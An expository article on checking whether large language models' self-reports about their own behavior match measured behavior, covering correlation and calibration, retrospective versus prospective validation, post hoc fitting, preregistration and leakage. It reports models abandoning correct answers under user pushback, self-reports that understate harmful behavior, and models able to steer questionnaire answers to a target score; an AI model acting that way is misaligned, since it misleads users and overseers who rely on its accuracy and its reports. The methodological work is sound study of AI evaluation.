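# Prospective and Retrospective Validation of AI Self-Reports

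## AI self-reports and the two ways of checking them

An AI self-report is a statement that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, makes about its own dispositions, values or likely behavior when asked. A developer might ask a model how often it would lie to a customer, whether it would misuse a tool, or how firmly it would hold to an answer when a user objects. The model usually gives a fluent reply. To find out whether the reply matches the model's behavior, the developer has to record both and compare them.

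Researchers ask for self-reports in several forms. One is the rating item, which comes from psychological questionnaires. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) had eleven models rate sentences such as "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently when answering moral dilemmas" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). They also used a standard personality inventory with much broader items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked for a frequency instead. Their prompt describes a situation and continues "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you", followed by an action, and the model must reply with a whole-number percentage. Another of their prompts describes two situations, and the model must name the one in which it is more likely to take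 the action.

Some self-reports concern a single act. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task in which a model must predict the first, second or third word of an answer it has not yet written. In another, the model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts, without reasoning step by step, the probabilities it would give to two courses of action if it did reason that way.

Instead of asking a model about its behavior, researchers can measure the behavior directly. This is cheap for short tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues spent about $200 on an experiment of roughly 103,000 model calls. Measurement costs more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools toward a goal. In one test that Blandfort and Pawar used, the model plays an airline's service agent. It must follow a policy of about 1,300 words, talk with a simulated customer who keeps pressing for something the policy forbids,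 and use tools that can change a reservation database. An episode can run to 40 steps, and estimating a single rate takes eight episodes. Asking the model for a frequency on the same task takes a short prompt and a one-number answer.

Other behavior cannot be measured at all. Blandfort and Pawar point out that behavioral tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. Long or multi-party interactions are also hard to stage faithfully. In these cases, a developer may have little evidence except the model's own account. Self-reports would be most useful where nobody can check them, so any trust in them has to come from checks on behavior that people can measure. Recent studies disagree about how well self-reports do on such checks.

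### Giving way under pushback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. One form of it is easy to count. A user asks a factual question and the model answers correctly, but when the user insists that a different answer is right, the model sometimes abandons its correct answer.

Blandfort and Pawar measured it with MMLU, a large bank of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They took 20 questions from each subject. The model answers a question, a scripted user turn pushes a different option, and the model answers again. The rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. Questions that it got wrong at the start drop out, so a model that answers 16 of the 20 law questions correctly and abandons 4 of those answers has a rate of 25 percent in law. Each subject is one *situation*, meaning one kind of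 task or circumstance in which investigators measure a behavior as a rate. (Blandfort and Pawar use the word "condition" for the same thing.)

The corresponding self-report is a list of 57 percentages, one per subject. For law, one might ask the model, "If you had answered 100 law questions correctly and the user insisted each time that you were wrong, how many answers would you change?" One would then ask the same question about physics, history and the other subjects.

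The measured rates are the *criterion*, the behavior against which the investigator checks the self-report. The term comes from mental testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains it with an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but does care about something a block-test score may predict. Similarly, a developer cares about the 57 percentages because they may predict the model's behavior.

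Researchers can choose a poor criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagined checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist had rated one patient "rigid" partly for straightening a desk blotter. The ratings were no better a sample of rigidity than the test was. Abandoning an exam answer after one scripted objection is likewise a fairly narrow sample of giving way to users. A model might hold firm on physics questions and still yield to a user who argues for an hour about a business plan.

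### Correlation and calibration

There are two common ways to score the 57 predicted rates against the 57 measured ones, and they can come apart completely.

*Correlation* measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the measured rates. Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the predicted rate in situation $i$, $y_i$ for the measured rate, and put a bar over a symbol for its average across situations. The usual (Pearson) correlation is

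$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to +1. A high value means the model gave higher percentages for subjects where it actually gives way more often.

*Calibration* is how closely the predicted rates match the observed rates in size. Blandfort and Pawar report the mean absolute error, which is the average of $|\hat{y}_i - y_i|$, and the signed bias, which is the average of $\hat{y}_i - y_i$. The signed bias is negative when the model understates how often it acts in the given way.

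Suppose a model gives way in 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of cases in four subjects. If it predicts 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent, the correlation is a perfect +1, the mean absolute error is 10 points and the bias is −10 points. If it predicts 25 percent for all four, the mean absolute error is again 10 points and the bias is zero, but the predictions don't help distinguish risky subjects from safe ones. The correlation is then undefined, because the predictions don't vary and the formula divides by zero; Blandfort and Pawar score such a flat prediction as zero. The correlation is useful for deciding where to put extra safeguards, but deciding whether the model is safe enough to release requires knowing the size of the rates, and a model that ranks its weaknesses perfectly while understating every one of them could badly mislead whoever makes that decision.

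The form of the question limits how a self-report can be scored. An investigator can correlate a percentage with behavior and also compare it with the observed rate. A rating from 1 to 7 or a choice between A and B gives only an ordering, which the investigator can correlate with behavior but can't compare with the observed rate.

The meaning of a correlation also depends on what it is calculated across. In personnel testing it is calculated across people, where each applicant has one test score and one later job rating. In the pushback example it is calculated across subjects within one model, and shows whether the model's answers identify the subjects in which it is weak. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated ratings with behavior across about 54 observations per model, which they produced by varying sampling settings, opening instructions and the policy named in the rating items. A high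 correlation there means that a model behaves more independently in the runs in which it reports more independence. That could be true of a model that can't identify its weak subjects, so a correlation from one design is little evidence about the other.

A correlation also doesn't show why two measures agree. Cronbach and Meehl described a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The coefficient and a description of the study are enough to report how well the test predicts sweating. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety goes further and needs other evidence. Similarly, showing that a model's reported percentages track the measured rates doesn't establish that the model has self-knowledge, since they might track the rates for unrelated reasons.

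### What "retrospective" can mean

Psychologists have long classified validity studies by the time between test and criterion. Cronbach and Meehl define a study as one of *predictive validity* if the investigator obtains the criterion some time after giving the test, and of *concurrent validity* if the investigator obtains both at essentially the same time. A concurrent study suits cases where one test will replace another, as when a school wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. A developer who wants an easier substitute for the pushback test also needs a concurrent study, but one who wants to know how the model will act next spring, with new users and tasks, needs a predictive study.

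The words "retrospective" and "prospective" are more confusing, because people apply them to both the question and the check. A question is retrospective in the everyday sense if it concerns something the model has already done. For example, in their honesty task, Kocielnik and colleagues showed the model a factual question with its earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 10. Whatever the tense of the question, *retrospective validation* means checking self-reports against behavior that the investigators had already observed when they settled the question, the scoring or the claim. *Prospective validation* means checking self-reports against behavior that the model produces after the investigators have fixed the prediction and the scoring rule.

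Tense and type of check vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Retrospective check | Prospective check |
|---|---|---|
| **Report about a past act** | An investigator has read the transcripts of a pushback test and counted the abandoned answers. The investigator shows the model its law transcripts, asks how many answers it abandoned, and compares the reply with the count. | The model says that it abandoned an answer because the user sounded certain. The investigator writes down what should follow if that is true (fewer abandoned answers when users sound hesitant) and only then runs conversations with hesitant users. |
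| **Report about a future or hypothetical act** | Last month's 57 rates are in a spreadsheet. The investigator asks the model how often it would give way in each subject, and compares the replies with the spreadsheet. | The model gives its 57 percentages. The investigator stores them with the scoring rule, then puts new questions to the model and measures the rates. |

The lower left cell is the easiest to mistake for something stronger. The question is about the future and may well use the word "predict", as the prompts in *Me, Myself, and π* do, but an investigator who already has the model's answers learns nothing about the future by asking it. More importantly, that investigator can try three wordings, drop the subjects in which the rates look odd, or switch scores, and see each time whether agreement improves. This is *post hoc fitting*, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

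### The date of the behavior and the date of the prediction

A check involves at least three dates: when the model behaved, when the investigators saw the behavior, and when they fixed the prediction and the scoring rule. The check is retrospective if they saw the behavior before fixing the prediction, and prospective if the behavior came after the prediction. If the behavior had already happened but the investigators had not yet seen it when they fixed the prediction, the prediction is *outcome-blinded*.

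*Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* proposes a procedure for this middle case. The organization that holds a dataset releases only part of it. The researcher writes an analysis script using that part and uploads the script to a permanent public registry. The organization releases the rest only after that. The same procedure could work for a company's logs of conversations in which users pushed back. The behavior would be months old, but whoever makes the prediction could not have fitted it to the withheld logs.

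The lock on the data makes this procedure credible. *Preregistration* is a dated public record of predictions and planned analyses, made before the researchers see the outcomes. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recommend it for AI research, where publication venues do not require it, because it lets reviewers tell a prediction from a "postdiction", a hypothesis formed after seeing the results. This works well when the experiment has yet to run, but the usual definition is looser. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* describes preregistration as fixing key decisions before data collection *or* analysis, and Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, argue that it is worth doing even when the data already exist. They are probably right, but the date on the record then proves less, because it shows when the researchers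 wrote the plan and not what they knew at the time. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* describes the worst case, in which a researcher runs several analyses, keeps the one with a notable result and then registers it.

A study can be preregistered and still be concurrent, as Blandfort and Pawar's was. For the pushback test, they used 34 subjects to develop their methods and held out 23. Before scoring any predictions on the held-out material for any of their tests, they wrote down their main claims with the direction and size they expected, and then scored once. That protects the claims against post hoc fitting, and "outcome-blinded" is probably the right label for them. But they collected self-reports and behavior from the same models in the same few months, June to August 2026. Registering the claims before scoring does not show whether a model's percentages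 from June would still hold in December.

The length of time between a self-report and the measurement it is checked against doesn't determine whether the check is prospective. An investigator who files the model's 57 percentages in the morning and measures the rates that afternoon has run a prospective check of concurrent validity. If another investigator collects the percentages in January and the rates in June, then picks the scoring rule in July after seeing both, the check is retrospective despite the five-month gap.

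The gap matters for AI models partly because the model behind a given name may change. Blandfort and Pawar note that the commercial deployments they queried change over time, and they ask readers who want to reproduce their numbers to use the stored measurements instead of measuring again.

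## Estimating how much agreement comes from fitting after the fact

An investigator who has already seen a model's measured rates can get its self-reports to agree with them, even if the reports carry no information about the model. How much false agreement this produces depends on how many choices were still open when the investigator saw the rates, and one can calculate it in simple cases.

### What an investigator can still change

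Suppose an investigator writes the self-report question after the pushback test is finished and the rates are known. The question could ask how many of 100 correct answers the model would change, how often it would keep its answer, or what it would do if an expert objected. The model will probably give somewhat different percentages for the three wordings, and one of them will match the measured rates best.

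If the self-report is a questionnaire, the investigator also decides which items to keep. Someone with 40 statements about independence, patience and deference can keep the 10 that track the rates and set aside the other 30 as unclear. General personality inventories also don't specify which trait should correlate with which behavior. Giving way might correlate with high agreeableness, low conscientiousness or high anxiety, and the investigator can easily write a plausible explanation for any of these after seeing which one does.

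Even the direction of scoring can be undecided. A model that rates itself as very considerate might be expected to give way more often, because considerate people avoid conflict, or less often, because considerate people tell the truth. Investigators can also exclude models or subjects for decent reasons, such as when a model refuses half the questions, answers "50" every time, or gets so few answers right at the start in one subject that its rate of giving way there is barely informative. But an investigator who has seen the results will tend to look for such reasons where agreement is poor, and there are 2,300 ways to drop three subjects out of 25.

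Free-text answers leave the most room for fitting after the fact. A model might reply, "I try to stay accurate while remaining open to correction," which fits a rate of 5 percent as well as a rate of 60 percent. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer warned that personality descriptions are often so general that they apply to everyone. He compared them to having two eyes, which doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, and on average they rated it above 4 out of 5 as a description of themselves.

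Choosing among five wordings, two ways of treating refusals and two lists of subjects already gives an investigator 20 possible analyses. Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation* quotes the philosopher John Worrall's complaint that any core idea can be built into a theory that has the right consequences. An investigator can easily protect the idea that a model knows its own weaknesses in this way, by blaming each failure on the wording.

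### Twenty wordings with no true relation

Suppose the investigator uses 25 of the exam subjects as the situations and tries 20 wordings. Suppose also that the model's percentages are unrelated to how often it gives way, so that the correlation across all possible subjects would be zero. For now, assume that the wordings are independent, meaning that the percentages from one are unrelated to those from another.

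Researchers usually judge a correlation by its *p*-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least that far from zero if there is no true relation. By convention they take *p* below .05 as a sign of a real one. With 25 situations, a correlation has to be beyond about .40 in either direction to pass. A single useless wording passes 5 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

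$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

This 64 percent includes correlations in the wrong direction. The chance that at least one wording passes with a positive correlation is about 40 percent. An investigator who can reverse the scoring has the full 64 percent chance of finding a wording that passes.

The size of the best correlation follows from how much correlations scatter by chance. With $n$ situations and no true relation, their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.204 for 25 situations. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.87 × 0.204 is about .38. The same calculation for other numbers of wordings gives:

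| Independent wordings tried | Chance of at least one *p* below .05 | Expected best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | .24 |
| 10 | 40% | .31 |
| 20 | 64% | .38 |
| 50 | 92% | .45 |

Measuring more situations makes the best chance correlation smaller. The best of 20 useless wordings would average about .25 with all 57 subjects, and about .67 with only 8 situations. But the chance that at least one useless wording looks "significant" stays at 64 percent however large the study is, because the cutoff for significance shrinks along with the scatter of chance correlations.

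If the investigator now tests the winning wording on 25 new subjects, the expected correlation is zero. The wording won because its percentages happened to correlate with the rates in the first 25, and they have no connection to the rates in the next 25.

Retesting the same 25 subjects with new exam questions is a much weaker check than testing new subjects. It removes the part of the lucky match that came from noise in the measured rates, but not the part that came from the model's actual rates in those subjects. For example, the model may actually give way often in law and seldom in physics, and the winning wording may have happened to produce a high number for law and a low one for physics. That match will persist however often we repeat the measurements, so only new subjects can show that it was luck.

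### When the wordings resemble one another

Real wordings are rarely independent, since most are paraphrases. If the percentages from any two of the 20 wordings correlate at $\rho$ across situations, the expected best correlation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. It is about .27 instead of .38 at $\rho = .5$, and about .17 at $\rho = .8$. The chance of at least one *p* below .05 falls to roughly 42 percent at $\rho = .5$, the same as with about eleven independent wordings, and to roughly 22 percent at $\rho = .8$, the same as with about five.

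Choosing among wordings raises the risk of a chance match only to the extent that the wordings draw different answers. If they all drew identical percentages, the risk would be the same 5 percent as with a single wording. But when one of 20 near-paraphrases matches the rates by chance, most of the others will match too, so an investigator who reports that the result "held across 20 wordings" may be reporting something close to a single result.

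An investigator can estimate $\rho$ without behavioral data by correlating the answers to the different wordings with each other. The other choices are harder to quantify. Nobody knows how many reasons for dropping a model an investigator would have found persuasive, so the 20-wordings figure is better for showing how fast the problem grows than for correcting a published correlation.

### Two demonstrations from psychological testing

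Picking one wording out of 20 is a mild form of fitting. Psychologists learned from tests of people that picking many items and adding up their scores is a far more powerful form.

In 1950 the psychologist Edward Cureton published a short satire called *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney*. Its "test" was a set of 85 numbered tags, and the criterion was the grades of 29 students, split into those at B or better and those below. For each student, Cureton shook the tags, threw them on a table and recorded which ones landed with the number up, as if each tag were an item the student had answered. He then ran an ordinary item analysis and kept the 24 tags that best separated the two groups, counting 9 in a student's favor and 15 against. The resulting scores correlated .82 with the grades of the same 29 students.

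It is possible to work out why the number is so high. Among 85 random tags and 29 students, the 24 most successful tags will each correlate with the grades at about .30 on average, once the investigator has chosen the direction of scoring. If $m$ items each correlate $\bar r$ with the criterion and are otherwise unrelated, their sum correlates with it at about

$$\frac{m\bar r}{\sqrt{m + m(m-1)\bar r^2}}.$$

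With 24 tags and $\bar r = .30$, this comes to .84, close to Cureton's result. Each tag's agreement with the grades is slight, but all 24 agree with the same 29 grades, so the agreements add up while the rest of the noise partly cancels.

The formula also applies to a questionnaire given to a language model. With 25 situations and 44 items, the length of the widely used Big Five Inventory, an investigator who keeps every item but uses the data to decide whether each one counts for or against should expect a correlation of about .74, even if the items are unrelated to each other and to behavior. Items on real questionnaires overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an investigator could still reach a high correlation without dropping any items.

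Cureton's tags were deliberately random, but Albert Kurtz had found the same failure with a real test and a real expert in a 1948 study, *A Research Test of the Rorschach Test*. Eighty sales managers at life insurance companies took the Rorschach, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Their companies considered 42 of them very satisfactory and 38 unsatisfactory. A Rorschach expert studied all 80 records and picked out 32 signs, 16 more common among the good managers and 16 more common among the poor ones. Scored on these signs, the test put 79 of the 80 managers in the right group. When Kurtz applied the same scoring to 41 new managers, 21 satisfactory and 20 not, the correlation with success was .02.

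A sample of 41 can't rule out a modest relation, such as a true correlation of .3, but Kurtz's result does show that nearly all of the original agreement came from the fitting. This seems the more worrying of the two demonstrations, since the expert presumably had a psychological reason for each sign and didn't know the signs were useless. Someone who reads a model's long account of itself with the behavioral results at hand is in much the same position as the expert.

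### Whether predicted evidence counts for more

Cureton and Kurtz show that fitted agreement can be worthless, but not that it is always worth less than predicted agreement. Philosophers of science have argued about that for nearly two centuries. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis *accommodates* data if someone designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. *Predictivism* is the view that prediction gives a hypothesis more support than accommodation does.

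The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the early dispute between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers would give them much weight.

Data used to build a hypothesis can still support it. The most extreme form of *strong predictivism*, the view that prediction is superior in itself, denies this. Ronald Giere defended that form in the 1980s, on the grounds that such data had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the draw. The hypothesis comes straight from the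 data, and the data support it very well. Deborah Mayo makes the same point with a class's average test score, which is calculated from the individual scores and could hardly be better supported by them. The claim that a model gives way in 25 percent of law questions is also constructed from the transcripts, and that doesn't make it worthless.

Dellsén points out an awkward consequence of the extreme view. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted a long series of results, and a scientist then adjusts it to cover one more while keeping its fit to the others. On the extreme view, the new version has no support, because the scientist designed it to fit everything, while the old, less adequate version keeps all of its support. Milder versions of strong predictivism avoid this, but Dellsén objects that they still give a "rather mysterious" importance to how a hypothesis came about. This objection seems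 to deserve a fuller answer than strong predictivists have given.

At the other extreme, John Maynard Keynes held that timing makes no difference and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, while someone who builds one to fit the data may have none. That other reason makes the hypothesis stronger, regardless of the order of events. In the case of self-reports, an investigator who had grounds for expecting a frequency question to work has a better hypothesis than one who picked it from 20 questions because it fitted the data. On Keynes's account, those grounds would support the hypothesis equally well if the investigator thought of them afterwards.

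Most philosophers now hold some form of *weak predictivism*, the view that successful prediction is a symptom of something else that matters. For Patrick Maher, that is a reliable method. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* retells Maher's thought experiment, in which Peter predicts 99 coin flips correctly without seeing them, while Adel watches the flips and then reports them. Both then say that the 100th flip will be heads. Most people would trust Peter, since 99 lucky guesses in a row are so improbable that he must have some way of knowing, while Adel's list is no evidence of such an ability.

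In Marc Lange's version of the example, the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. Adel's forecast for the 100th then looks about as good as Peter's, because anyone can see the pattern. So prediction matters most when nobody can tell by inspection whether a hypothesis reflects a real pattern. This is usually the case with self-reports, since readers can't tell where a list of 25 percentages came from just by looking at it.

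### Overfitting as the explanation

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer the version of weak predictivism that bears most directly on post hoc fitting. A hypothesis that follows the data too closely *overfits* them, which means it has absorbed their noise and will do badly on new data. Hitchcock and Sober propose that accommodation is defective only when the investigator's methods fail to guard against overfitting.

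Hitchcock and Sober compare two scientists who have the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees everything before building a theory to fit it. If both arrive at the same theory, or if we can inspect both theories and score them for overfitting, it doesn't matter that only Penny made predictions. If we can't see the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to trust hers more. Hitchcock and Sober also describe cases where fitting after the fact is plainly harmless. For example, Marsha lays a tape measure along her desk, reads 150 and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimeters wide, which she can do without first predicting the width.

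For scoring theories they use the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), a formula that estimates how well a model will predict new data. A "model" here is a statistical one, such as a straight line with an unknown slope. Its score is

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k,$$

where $L(M)$ is the best-fitting version of the model and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Each additional parameter has to improve the fit by at least one unit to be worth including.

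The formula would not correct for trying 20 wordings, because it penalizes the slope but not the 19 wordings that the investigator threw away. A sloping line that predicts the measured rates from the model's percentages has one more parameter than a flat line at the average rate, so it incurs a penalty of 1. With 25 situations, a correlation of .38 improves the fit by about 1.9 units, so the AIC favors the sloping line, even though one would expect that correlation from the best of 20 useless wordings. This fits the view of Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, that such formulas can't generally replace prediction, partly because they work only when certain assumptions hold.

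An investigator can also correct for the search by requiring a stronger correlation from the best wording. Dividing the .05 cutoff by 20 raises the required correlation from .40 to about .58 and keeps the chance of a false positive across all 20 wordings at 5 percent or less. By Hitchcock and Sober's standard, a study that did this would be acceptable even though the investigator had already seen the behavior. But the correction depends on an accurate count of the wordings tried, so an investigator who tried 20 and remembers five will set the required correlation too low.

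The count matters on Mayo's approach, where a hypothesis passes a *severe* test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. Mayo's example is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. Some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance, so finding them was not a severe test. Rubin (2025) argues that this worry about inflated error rates belongs to Mayo's approach and does not arise on Karl Popper's, which looks at the theory. That may justify setting the count aside where a theory determines which test to run. Current theories of self-knowledge in language models don't determine how a question should be worded, so the count seems hard to ignore for self-reports.

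### A study with no free choices

These positions are easier to compare in a case where nobody could have fitted the analysis to the data. Suppose an investigator has last month's rates of a behavior for 25 subjects. The investigator copies a frequency question word for word from an earlier publication, asks it once per subject, keeps every subject and computes one correlation, .45. A colleague follows the same steps but measures the behavior next month, and also gets .45.

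Only a strong predictivist who defines prediction by date would say that the colleague has better evidence, and few philosophers still define it that way. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, yet physicists took it as strong confirmation, apparently because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. If a prediction is instead a result that wasn't used to build the hypothesis, both studies are predictions, and even Giere's extreme view would treat them alike. Keynes would too, provided that both investigators had the same grounds for choosing the question. Hitchcock and Sober would as well, since neither investigator adjusted anything. A weak predictivist would agree if the reader knows there were no free choices.

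The two studies differ in practice on that condition. The colleague's dates show that the rates could not have influenced the question. For the first study, readers have only the investigator's word, and the investigator may be sincerely wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who knew a result beforehand may have unconsciously tailored a theory to it. The investigator also had several published questions to choose from, and could have decided not to write up the study if the correlation had been .05. Choi argues that every kind of predictivist therefore has some reason to want preregistration.

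In a puzzle that Choi takes from Alan Musgrave, two scientists propose the same theory, but only one of them used a certain set of data to build it. Do the data confirm the theory? Similarly, suppose a third investigator tried 20 wordings on the same 25 rates and settled on the one that the first investigator copied. Both investigators have the same wording, data and correlation of .45, and it seems odd that the result should mean something different for each of them.

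The oddity mostly goes away if one asks how often each procedure would produce such a result if there were no true relation. Copying one question would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 2 percent of the time, while trying 20 independent wordings would give at least one nearly 40 percent of the time. A reader who knows about both studies can rely on the first and ignore the third investigator's search. But if the other 19 wordings failed, whatever the successful one picked up depends heavily on how the question is worded.

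Studying old behavior also has an advantage. Dellsén points out that a scientist who has published a prediction has a motive to manipulate or fabricate data so that it comes true, while data that existed before the hypothesis can't have been doctored to suit it. Outright fraud may be rare, but a milder version could easily affect self-report studies. Counting abandoned exam answers takes little judgment, but deciding whether a model "gave in" during an hour's argument about a business plan takes a lot. A grader who knows that the model predicted a rate of 10 percent may resolve the doubtful cases to match. This can't happen if graders finish their work before anyone asks the model for a prediction.

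## Auditing a check against past behavior

An investigator who used a single wording and dropped no subjects can still get false agreement if information about the results reached the model, the question or the scoring before the comparison. Any route by which this happens is called *leakage*. An auditor should look for five such routes in a published check, and needs to know in which direction each one biases the result and what experiment would reveal it.

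### Training text about the model

If a company publishes how often its model gives way under pushback in each subject, and later trains the model on web text that includes those rates, the model can answer a question about its rate in law by recalling the published figure. This raises the agreement between its self-reports and its measured behavior, but only on the published benchmark. The simplest test is to name the benchmark and ask the model for the figures. Reciting them shows that the model has seen them, but a model that can't recite them may still have absorbed them. A better test therefore compares agreement on the published subjects with agreement on similar subjects without published rates.

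Well-known questionnaires leak in a similar way. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, gave 21 models the items from four popular questionnaires. The models almost always identified which trait an item measures, with an average accuracy score of 0.94, where guessing among five traits would give 0.2. The more advanced models could also choose answers to produce a target score when asked. On a five-point scale, they missed the target by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers. The models were much worse at recalling the wording, and their average attempt to reproduce an item was no closer to it in meaning than a generic definition of the trait. Rewording a familiar item therefore probably doesn't stop the leak, because the models can identify what it measures. The study shows that models can aim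 for a score when told to, but not that they do so unprompted.

Companies also train models on text that expresses the character they intend. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced statements about consciousness through two families of small models whose training text is public. Stock denials such as "I am not conscious" were almost absent from the huge body of text used in the first stage of training, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers selected for the next stage. The study covers models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and there is no measured rate of consciousness to compare a report with. It shows where a self-description can come from but does not test how well it predicts behavior.

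Text describing a model's intended character can raise or lower the agreement between its self-report and its behavior. If a company describes its model as firm under pressure and the model is firm, the report will match the behavior even if the model has no knowledge of its own conduct. If the model gives way, the same text makes a mismatch more likely. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-reports understated harmful behavior by 19 percentage points on average. This is consistent with the influence of such text, but it could have other causes.

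Chat models receive each conversation in a template, hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is. Šekrst found that without the template, the tuned models lost most of their trained self-description and wrote much as they had before the second stage. This result suggests a test in which an investigator removes the template and checks whether a self-report changes. If it changes completely, it probably belongs to the assistant character that the company trained. The behavior may change as well, so the investigator has to measure both the self-report and the behavior, with and without the template.

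Training text can also change the behavior itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AI systems act. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent. Here, the same documents may produce both the self-report and the behavior. A developer can still use the agreement between the two to predict behavior, as long as the behavior keeps following the text. But that agreement isn't evidence that the model has any access to its own tendencies.

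### Earlier behavior left in the conversation

A chat model reads the whole conversation every time it replies. If an investigator runs the pushback test and then asks in the same conversation how often the model gives way, the model can count the times it did so, which makes its report more likely to match its behavior. Information about the test can also reach the model less obviously, through a memory feature that carries notes between conversations or a summary that the investigator's software adds to the prompt.

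The test is to ask the same question in a new conversation, with memory off and the same opening instructions, and measure how much agreement falls. Kocielnik and colleagues collected ratings both in the same session as the behavior and in separate sessions, which makes this comparison possible.

Another test is to give the conversation to a different model and ask it to make the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar ran a similar test. They showed each model its own measured rates in some situations and asked it to predict its rates in others. The average correlation rose from .04 with only a description of the situation to .19 with this history, but a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached .28 with the same history. Any competent reader can therefore use the information in the history, so a model that answers with its own transcripts in view deserves no special credit for having written them.

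### A question writer who knows the results

The wording of a question can carry information about the outcome even if the writer tried only one version. Suppose the writer knows that the model often gives way in law and seldom in physics. The writer asks how often the model would change its answer in law "if a persistent user cited a precedent", and how often it would "abandon an established result" in physics. Almost any model would give a higher number for law. The model's answers would then agree with its past behavior because of how the questions were worded, a difference the writer may not have noticed.

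To test for this, an auditor can put the same questions to a model whose measured rates have a different pattern, or to people who know nothing about either model. If their answers fit the first model's rates, then either the wording of the questions hints at the rates or everyone can guess which subjects are difficult. The auditor can separate these explanations by asking again with a fixed template in which only the name of the subject changes. An investigator who uses such a template from the start avoids the wording problem.

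Medical researchers have the same worry about doctors who assess a patient's risk factors after learning what happened to the patient. One item on PROBAST, a standard checklist for judging studies of prediction models, is whether the assessors worked "without knowledge of outcome data", as quoted in *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma*. *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* found no such blinding for 30 of 39 models. The lack of blinding is probably more serious when checking self-reports against past behavior, because wording a self-report question takes much more judgment than assessing some clinical predictors, such as a laboratory value.

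### A scorer who has seen the report

Personnel psychologists call the fourth route *criterion contamination*. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. The score may influence the rating as much as the employee's ability does. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) defines the term more broadly, calling a criterion contaminated if it includes things that are not part of the job or if irrelevant factors affect it. It adds that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictor. When a scorer has seen the AI's self-report, the correlation is complete, because the self-report is both the irrelevant factor and the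 predictor.

A small influence is enough to matter. Suppose the self-reports are unrelated to the true rates and vary about as much, and the scorer moves each rate a fraction $w$ of the way toward the model's prediction. The correlation between prediction and score is then

$$r = \frac{w}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}}.$$

If self-reports and behavior are uncorrelated, a scorer who moves each recorded rate 20 percent of the way toward the self-report produces a correlation of about .24. Moving it 30 percent of the way produces about .39.

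Self-reports can influence the scoring of old behavior when someone grades or regrades stored transcripts after collecting the reports. This can also happen by accident with an automated grader, if the transcript it receives includes the model's statement about itself. The auditor can regrade a sample with the self-reports removed and compare the scores. A more sensitive test is to attach false self-reports to transcripts at random and check whether the scores move toward them. A scorer who distrusts models might move the scores away from the reports, and the same test would detect that too. It would not detect a bias shared by the self-report and an LLM grader that never sees the report.

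### One benchmark for both tuning and testing

Investigators who choose the prompt format that gives the best agreement, and then report agreement on the same material, are fitting the format to the data after the fact. Blandfort and Pawar guarded against this by separating development situations from held-out ones. They tested whether a model's predictions fit its own behavior better than they fit other models' behavior. In the development data, this advantage was concentrated in two tests, one of misuse under pressure and one of exam performance. In the held-out data, the advantage on those tests was −.11 and +.03. Without the split, they might have reported that models have self-knowledge in those two areas.

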